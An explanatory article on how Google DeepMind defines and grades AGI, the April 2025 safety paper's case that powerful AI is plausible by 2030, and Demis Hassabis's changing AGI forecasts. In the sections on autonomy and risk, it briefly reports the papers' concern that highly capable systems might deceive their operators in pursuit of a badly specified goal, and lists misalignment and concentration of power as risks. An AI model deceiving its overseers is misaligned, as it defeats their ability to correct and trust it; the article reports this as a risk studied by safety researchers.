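# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on AGI: levels, timelines and the pace of impact

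## How Google DeepMind defines AGI and grades progress towards it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about how many tasks an AGI must handle and which people it must match, so forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be predicting different things.

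Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on technology and security. Shane Legg independently came up with it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, Gizmodo reports, and as Google DeepMind it now builds the Gemini models.

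Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. He led Google DeepMind as chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). In a message to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis said that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture".

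### Six principles for a definition

Google DeepMind's researchers published their scale for AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) and have revised the text since. Legg is a co-author. Hassabis is not, and he uses his own definition of AGI, along with an "Einstein test", so the dates he gives for AGI do not refer to any level on this scale.

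The authors first went through nine existing definitions. OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months, a test of profit and little else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI because they could do so many different things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a system gets its code or its mathematics wrong too often. They ended up with six principles:

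1. Capabilities, not processes. A system qualifies by what it can do. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Generality and performance. Breadth and quality both count.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. An AGI needs no robot body, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.
4. Potential, not deployment. Showing the ability is enough.
5. Ecological validity. Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even where such tasks are hard to score.
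6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Graded levels do more for policy and forecasting than one finishing line, much as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

Under the fourth principle, which has the largest consequences, a system counts as an AGI once it can do the required tasks well enough, whether or not anybody has put it to work. "Levels of AGI" argues that requiring deployment would introduce hurdles unrelated to ability, such as law and public acceptance. For example, a definition may require that a system could substitute for workers, but not that it has. AGI could therefore arrive years before it affects society. A company could have an AGI on its servers while employment figures stand still, so flat employment figures are weak evidence against AGI.

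"Levels of AGI" does not use deployment to decide whether a system is an AGI, which makes its definition harder for outsiders to apply. They can count the jobs AI takes over, but they cannot easily examine an unreleased model. The question therefore has to be settled by tests, and the paper describes what a good test would look like but leaves others to build it.

### Performance against generality

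The scale is a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task, measured as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
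| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
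| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is superintelligence (ASI) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until it took the name "Exceptional" from Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper, which treats that level as the one to prepare for.

The levels compare AI with skilled adults, which makes them harder to reach than they look. For writing English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, and by the same logic the group for tax law is people who know tax law. Even a Competent AGI (Level 2) would therefore be as good as the median lawyer, chemist and programmer all at once, a breadth no individual person can match.

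The last column dates from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots at Level 1. They judged that language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other things, including mathematics. The judgement on mathematics is long out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, lists among recent AI results a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It still describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" for AGI.

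The grid is most useful for comparing other people's definitions of AGI. "Levels of AGI" places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 and the one in OpenAI's charter closer to Level 4. Level 2 fits the largest number of older definitions, including Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Two people could agree on every fact about every model and still disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023 or is years off, because they define it differently.

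Placing an actual system is harder, because the general column depends on a number that the authors decline to supply. Take an invented system and 100 tasks. It reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 95 of them, the 90th on 80 and the 99th on 60. Its level then depends on what share of the tasks a system has to pass:

| Share of tasks required | Level of the invented system |
| --- | --- |
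| up to 60% | 4: Exceptional AGI |
| above 60%, up to 80% | 3: Expert AGI |
| above 80%, up to 95% | 2: Competent AGI |
| above 95% | 1: Emerging AGI, if it at least matches unskilled people on the rest |

Morris and colleagues say that a rating requires performance at that level on "most" tasks. If "most" means a simple majority, the system is Exceptional. They also say that the share will probably be very high, though short of 100%, and they mention 90% as an example of the kind of rule they are not yet ready to adopt. Under that rule the same system is only Competent, which is two levels lower and requires matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults rather than the 99th.

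The list of tasks matters just as much. "Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. If they added 20 tasks and the invented system fell below the median on all of them, it would pass 95 of 120 at the 50th percentile, or 79%. Under a 90% rule, it would drop to Level 1 without having become any worse. The paper also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning a new skill were compulsory, and were among the system's five original failures, the system could not reach Level 2 at any pass mark.

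"Potential" is also ambiguous, because a system's rating depends partly on who uses it during the test. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but says it may only be Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that get the best out of it.

### Autonomy and risk

A capable system need not act alone, so "Levels of AGI" grades autonomy on a separate scale. In the paper's terms, capability "unlocks" a way of working with AI, but people still choose whether to adopt it.

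| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely unlocked by | Example risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | – | those of the status quo |
| 1: Tool | the human controls the task and automates parts of it | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | the AI takes a substantial role when a human calls on it | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
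| 3: Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | treating the AI as a person, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads and the human guides it | Expert AGI | mass labour displacement, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, ASI | misalignment, concentration of power |

A learner driver or a driving examiner may want the automation off, even in a perfect self-driving car. Similarly, the owners of an AGI might limit its autonomy for some jobs and let it work independently on others.

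Greater capability reduces some risks and increases others. An Expert AGI should make fewer plain mistakes than a Competent one, but it would threaten far more jobs. Morris and colleagues expect most harm from systems below Expert to come from how people use them, whether maliciously or by accident. Their concern about extreme and existential risk is mainly with the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

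"Levels of AGI" makes its most striking social prediction about a lower level, Competent AGI, which the caption to its grid says "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". The caption gives no mechanism or timescale. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the paper's focus on "potential, not deployment", because a system that nobody uses changes very little. The paper's autonomy scale is more careful and ties rapid societal change to use, listing it as a risk of working with AI as a collaborator.

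The table in the 2023 paper suggests that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI, which now looks outdated. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI that autonomously found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. The 2023 paper did allow for this, saying that uneven ability may unlock higher autonomy for particular tasks.

### The 2026 framework: ten faculties and a human sample

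In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the missing test for AGI. Burnell and colleagues, who again include Legg but not Hassabis, replace the open-ended list of tasks with ten faculties from the study of human cognition. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these eight.

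Their procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent third party should audit both tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Testers then calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile of ten scores, each with a margin of uncertainty.

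This makes the invented example somewhat less arbitrary. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, whatever it scores on the other nine, so nobody has to decide what share of faculties is enough. But a similar choice arises within each faculty, because each covers many tasks whose results must be combined into one score. The paper leaves the method open, between simple aggregation and more elaborate statistical models. It also doesn't name a score that makes a system an AGI. Even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, the paper calls for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions.

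The human comparison group has also changed, from adults who have the skill in question to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Suppose only two out of 100 such adults can do a certain task at all. A system that beats one of those two and the other 98 is at the 99th percentile of the 2026 sample, but at the 50th percentile of the skilled adults in the 2023 grid. The two groups give nearly the same result for reading or everyday memory, but on specialist work a system rated Exceptional under the 2026 paper can be rated Competent under the 2023 one.

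Many of the tests still had to be written. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April. One winner, zxsimon, describes a benchmark for executive functions in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. A full profile would need tests for all ten faculties and a human sample for each.

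The profiles in the March paper are of hypothetical systems. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months earlier, gives figures for real models, though only on two tests. It studies jagged intelligence, the tendency of AI to be strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. Morris and colleagues subtract the human average from a model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values at three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles.

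The paper condenses each profile into a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of these results, which fell from 1.50 to 0.91. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the two results, so the fall means the newer model gained more on puzzles than on mathematics. The paper presents the numbers as an illustration of the method, and they are a very poor measure of generality.

### Objections to grading AGI by percentile

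Uneven ability is the main difficulty with giving a system a single grade. A model could fail at enough simple things to stay at Level 1 and still program well enough to upend an industry. Morris and colleagues accept much of this in the jaggedness paper, which they present as their own opinion and not company policy. They redefine a level as a floor of general ability, which a system can far exceed in some skills, and grant that very jagged systems could transform society long before any system reaches AGI. They would publish the floor and the jaggedness together. This is a sensible change, but it also makes the definition stricter. A floor across all skills rules out the few failures that the 2023 definition allows, so on a strict reading the invented system, which is below the median on five tasks, would no longer count as Competent.

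A percentile also doesn't show *how* a system fails. Two systems with identical scores share a cell in the Levels grid even if one fails where people do and the other fails without warning on something trivial. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes this point about jagged intelligence in general, rather than about the grid, describing the problem as "not just one of task failure, but of failure type". Competent adults compensate for their weak spots, as a procrastinating student does after getting a D. AI systems often lack the processes behind such recoveries, so people's intuitions about where a system will succeed next are badly off. One remedy the paper suggests is to reproduce the processes of human thought, which conflicts with the principle of "capabilities, not processes". Morris and colleagues concede in a footnote that research into the inner workings of models may one day make process-based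 measures possible. Both Google DeepMind frameworks also include metacognition, so a test could show whether a system notices and corrects its own errors, though it would not predict where those errors will occur.

The jaggedness paper warns that cognitive frameworks based on people may lead testers to overlook abilities that people lack. It adds that nobody has yet shown that AI systems with high scores on cognitive tests also do well at practical work. Burnell helped write that paper, and Burnell and colleagues repeat both reservations in the March framework. They call their list of faculties a starting point and say that anyone deploying a system must still test it on the actual job.

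*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single fixed standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This is easier to explain than a grid of levels and two reference groups. Burnell and colleagues cite the paper among earlier efforts that, in their view, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own work will also lack such comparisons until they have a human sample.

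The human performance that AI is measured against changes over time, because people with better tools can do more. Morris and colleagues left open whether the human comparison group may use AI, and thought the answer might vary by task. Genewein and colleagues fix the comparison by placing AGI at roughly the median of today's individuals. Their standard for superintelligence is well above Level 5. A system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. In their report, plain "AGI" means Competent AGI, which they describe as roughly as intelligent as a single human, dropping the earlier word "skilled". The April 2025 safety paper is about a system two levels above Competent AGI.

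## Why the April 2025 safety paper finds powerful AI plausible by 2030

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, which required some view of when AGI might arrive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were "highly uncertain" but found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. By powerful AI they mean Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile level of the 2023 grid. They do not call this outcome probable or give a percentage. The co-authors include Legg but not Hassabis.

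They make five assumptions about how AI will develop:

1. Developers will keep building on the current paradigm.
2. AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people.
3. Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, so a wide range of dates is reasonable, including early ones.
4. AI that does research may speed up the development of better AI.
5. General ability will grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort.

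### Compute, algorithms and a factor of 185,000

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm loosely, as systems that use learning and search to turn large amounts of computation and data into ability, along with the tools and agent software that developers build around language models. Their examples of systems outside it are programs that barely learn and digital emulations of human brains. The definition covers almost anything a large laboratory was likely to try before 2030, so the assumption that the paradigm will continue is easy to accept. It is harder to show that the inputs can keep growing at their recent pace.

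Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, grew about fourfold a year for the largest models between 2010 and 2024. Mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest. To judge whether the growth in compute can last, Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla and other researchers, which looked for limits in electric power, chips, training data and the minimum time a network needs to process each step. The study found a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible in 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think developers might pay this because labour earns more than half of the world's income, so the reward for automating it is enormous.

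Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate by Ho and others. Shah and colleagues see no clear reason for that pace to change while compute and data keep growing. They don't multiply the two trends together, but the sum is short:

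| Input | Growth | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4 times a year | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 times every eight months | 2^7.5 ≈ 181 |
| Effective compute (the product) | | ≈ 185,000 |

If both trends held, a developer in 2030 could train a model as if with 185,000 times the compute of 2025. (The 2030 run is 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, and not 1,024 times, because GPT-4 came out two years before the paper.)

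The multiplication treats the two trends as independent, which isn't quite right. Many algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Some of the past gain in efficiency therefore depended on growth in compute, and if compute stopped growing, the factor of 181 would shrink.

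A bigger gap in the argument is that Shah and colleagues never convert effective compute into a percentile of skilled adults. They argue only that more of the same inputs should bring "meaningful" gains and that human ability is no natural stopping point. They have good evidence that AI can pass human level on particular tasks. In chess, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. But the absence of a ceiling doesn't show how fast AI will improve. They chose 2030 largely because they think five years is as far ahead as they can make informed estimates of the inputs. Their figures support the claim that progress could continue at full speed until then, but don't establish whether that would be enough for Exceptional AGI.

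By late 2026, compute appeared to be behind this schedule and algorithms ahead of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the fourfold trend, the largest run three years after GPT-4 would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times as much. The comparison is rough because the trend describes the industry's largest runs, while Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Even a developer at 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2032 by quadrupling compute every year.

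Lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. These spending figures cover far more than single training runs, so they are compatible with modest runs and a lot of other computing.

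Kaplan attributes the low training figures to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited algorithms, not just more compute, for much of the recent gain in ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Part of this gain comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this second stage does not affect pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports.

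Effective compute can grow just as fast when more of the growth comes from algorithms, so none of this counts against 2030. But the 2025 argument now depends less on its best-documented part, the study of power and chips, and more on algorithmic efficiency, which Shah and colleagues admitted was hard to forecast.

### What earlier forecasters expected

Shah and colleagues survey older forecasts to show that a wide range of dates is reasonable. In the table, "transformative AI" means AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

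| Source | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | median 2052; 15% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | median 2040; 15% by 2030 |
| Davidson, 2021 | programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as people | 8% by 2036 |
| Davidson, 2023 | transformative AI | median 2043 |
| AI researchers, surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2061, 2060 and 2047 |
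| Metaculus users, October 2024 | an AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2029 | 80%, up from 26% in May 2020 |

None of these forecasts is about Exceptional AGI. The medians all fall well after 2030, and the only probability for 2030 itself is Cotra's 15%. Metaculus users were far more confident, but they were forecasting whether an AI would pass a test in which judges interview it and several people for two hours each. The AI passes if it fools two judges out of three, which it could do without being a first-rate chemist.

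Shah and colleagues also give reasons to distrust forecasts in general. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good projected an intelligent machine for around 1993. In 2015 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 AI predictions and found that experts contradicted one another and made predictions that looked no different from those of non-experts. Many forecasters placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Shah and colleagues use this record only to justify wide uncertainty. It is as much a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of 2030 as anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away.

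### Foom or fizzle

Steady trends might not be the quickest route to 2030. If AI does AI research, each improvement could help produce the next one. Shah and colleagues examine this with a model from growth economics, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research effort, so I grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, which researchers call "foom". If r is below 1, progress slows, or "fizzles". If r is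 exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. With β at 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. In the model, an infinite number of doublings then fits into about 62 months, though physical limits would stop the doublings long before that. With β at 1.2, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes more than two years.

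The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and other researchers estimated r at 0.83. A value below 1 would mean that the acceleration fizzles out, but the standard error is 0.15, so a value of 1 is still possible. In computer vision and several other fields, the central estimates are above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. "Plausible" is a fair description of this evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which would slow the process down, and growth in the number of chips, which would speed it up.

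Some economists were much more sceptical. Nordhaus judged economic growth of 20% a year to be at least a century away, and Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9% to US GDP within ten years. Shah and colleagues counter with economic models in which growth explodes once machines can replace workers. Both arguments concern the whole economy, but AI could speed up AI research long before it has much effect on GDP, so the sceptics could be right about growth even if the paper is right about AI research.

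A more direct objection in 2025 was that the paper had no measurement of AI speeding up AI development as a whole, only proxies such as chess software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since supplied one. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot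 check much of the reasoning.

If progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that training compute also contributes to progress, so better algorithms alone would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

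Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster will also give them more chips for experiments. Accounting for those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The post uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times the research compute would nearly double progress without any help from AI. The 2025 model left out research compute. METR's findings make it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to AI research, but they don't show that r is above 1, so a company could double its pace once and then slow down.

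### Smooth in inputs, fast on the calendar

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is approximately continuous relative to inputs, meaning that general ability will not jump while compute, data and research effort grow gradually. This assumption is compatible with runaway acceleration because it sets no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, ability could rise by the usual amount for each unit of research and still advance by a decade's worth in that year. Shah and colleagues accept that expert-level automation of AI research could well look like a sudden jump in calendar time.

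The paper's evidence for continuity is strongest for broad averages. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less compute than the model took. Single tasks are less predictable, and models sometimes go from failure to success rather suddenly. Strict scoring can exaggerate these jumps. If an answer needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the reliability of each step from 70% to 97% takes the success rate from 3% to 74%. Shah and colleagues concede that a smoother measure doesn't remove the difficulty of prediction, since people usually care about the complete answer.

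Progress since then has mostly been faster, but without very large jumps. In August 2025, Greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no such jumps. The length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But that speedup began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so it is better evidence that a new technique caused it than that automated research did.

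Shah and colleagues conclude that developers need safety mitigations they can apply at any time to systems built with current methods. Continuity should let developers test these mitigations on each generation of models before a much stronger one arrives, although acceleration could leave very little time for this.

### From plausible by 2030 to likely in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, makes the boldest forecast based on METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will likely be able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would qualify as Exceptional AGI, so if they are right, the safety paper's "plausible by 2030" was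 much too cautious.

They calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Simple extrapolations from the new figure put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the median in their full model, adjusted to fit the figure, is February 2027. One heavily redacted report about one company is limited evidence for these estimates. Tadepalli's correction alone would lower the 1.7 to below 1.5. The group's forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of the automated researcher arriving before 2029.

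The 2025 forecast is too vague to test well. Exceptional AGI still has no agreed pass mark, so people may dispute at the end of 2030 whether it has arrived. Even if they agreed that it had not, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it called the event merely plausible. The forecast is still adequate for a safety team, which only has to decide whether the possibility is serious enough to prepare for. Citing the paper as a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 overstates its claim.

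## When Hassabis expects AGI

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He argues that an AGI has to match everything a brain can do because the brain is the only general intelligence we know of. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a February event at the Indian Institute of Science, he says that this definition "has never changed" in the 20 to 30 years he has worked on AI. A month earlier he had added "And I mean all", according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He wants a system that can come up with groundbreaking new conjectures, as a new Einstein would, and not only solve existing ones, or one that can make art on the level of Picasso or Mozart.

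### The Einstein test

At the February event Hassabis proposed a test for this kind of originality. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. (The transcript misprints 1915 as 1950.) He thought AI was still "a few years away" from passing.

He has since given a second version. In a July interview with Semafor, summarised in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, the cut-off is 1901 and the AI has to produce special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) writes that the AI must also produce Einstein's other discoveries of 1905, such as his explanation of the photoelectric effect, and dates this version to February, but the February transcript has 1911. A model with the 1911 cut-off could read Einstein's early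 papers on relativity and gravity, but would still have to work out that mass curves space and time. The 1901 cut-off would exclude those papers, but the model would need much simpler mathematics.

Either version requires far more than Competent AGI. Even Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile, could fail, because almost none of the best physicists of 1911 could have found general relativity. Hassabis also counts robotics as part of AGI, as he said in a January 2026 debate in Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Google DeepMind's grid leaves out physical tasks. His date for AGI should therefore be later than a date for Exceptional AGI, which the April 2025 safety paper called plausible by 2030.

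The test doesn't work on an ordinary chatbot, because its training data already includes Einstein's work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment on this problem. An open-weight OpenAI model had to pick which of two explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the researchers used the real names and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when they disguised them. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognizable even with its symbols renamed.

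A fair test needs a model trained only on old text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model card, describes one attempt, which began with training on 22 billion tokens (word fragments) written before 1900. The developers then trained the model to reason about experimental results that contradict the physics of the time, and this version scored 0.58 on their physics evaluation. But they chose the contradictions knowing which later physics would explain them, and spotting the right anomaly is a large part of making such a discovery. Willison notes that the developers of another model cite Hassabis's question about 1911, but they trained it on text up to 1930, after general relativity had been published. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so a failure by one of these small models would be weak evidence about current methods, though a pass would be remarkable.

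### The forecasts in calendar years

Hassabis gives two kinds of forecast, which news reports often mix up. Some are loose ranges, such as the five to ten years in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* and the five to eight years in IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). Others include a probability, as when he told Wired in June 2025 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. He also said in that interview that Google DeepMind was "dead on track". *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports the interview but omits the probability.

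When Hassabis spoke of a "very good chance" in April 2026, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he presumably meant more than 50%, but he didn't give a number. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he gave a date of 2030, plus or minus a year, though the automated transcript garbles it as "20, 30". His latest forecast, from a Wall Street Journal profile, is AGI within three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

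| Date | Where | Range | Stated probability | Calendar years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | briefing in London, via CNBC | five to ten years | none | 2030–2035 |
| June 2025 | Wired | five to ten years | about 50% | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos debate | by the end of the decade | 50% | by 2030 |
| January 2026 | same debate | five to ten years | none | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | five to eight years | none | 2031–2034 |
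| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | within five years | "very good chance" | by 2031 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | about three to five years | none | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | two to three years | none | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's two Davos forecasts don't fit together well. A 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before the other forecast's window of five to ten years from January 2026, which begins in January 2031. His ranges are evidently rough, so a change of a year may not mean much.

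Hassabis's forecast still moved much earlier between March 2025 and October 2026, mainly because he dropped the late dates. The near end of his range moved 17 months earlier, from March 2030 to October 2028, and the far end moved more than five years earlier, from March 2035 to October 2029. But in a January 2025 interview he had said AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030, and the October 2026 forecast falls inside that window. He became more cautious in 2025 and then returned to roughly his earlier forecast.

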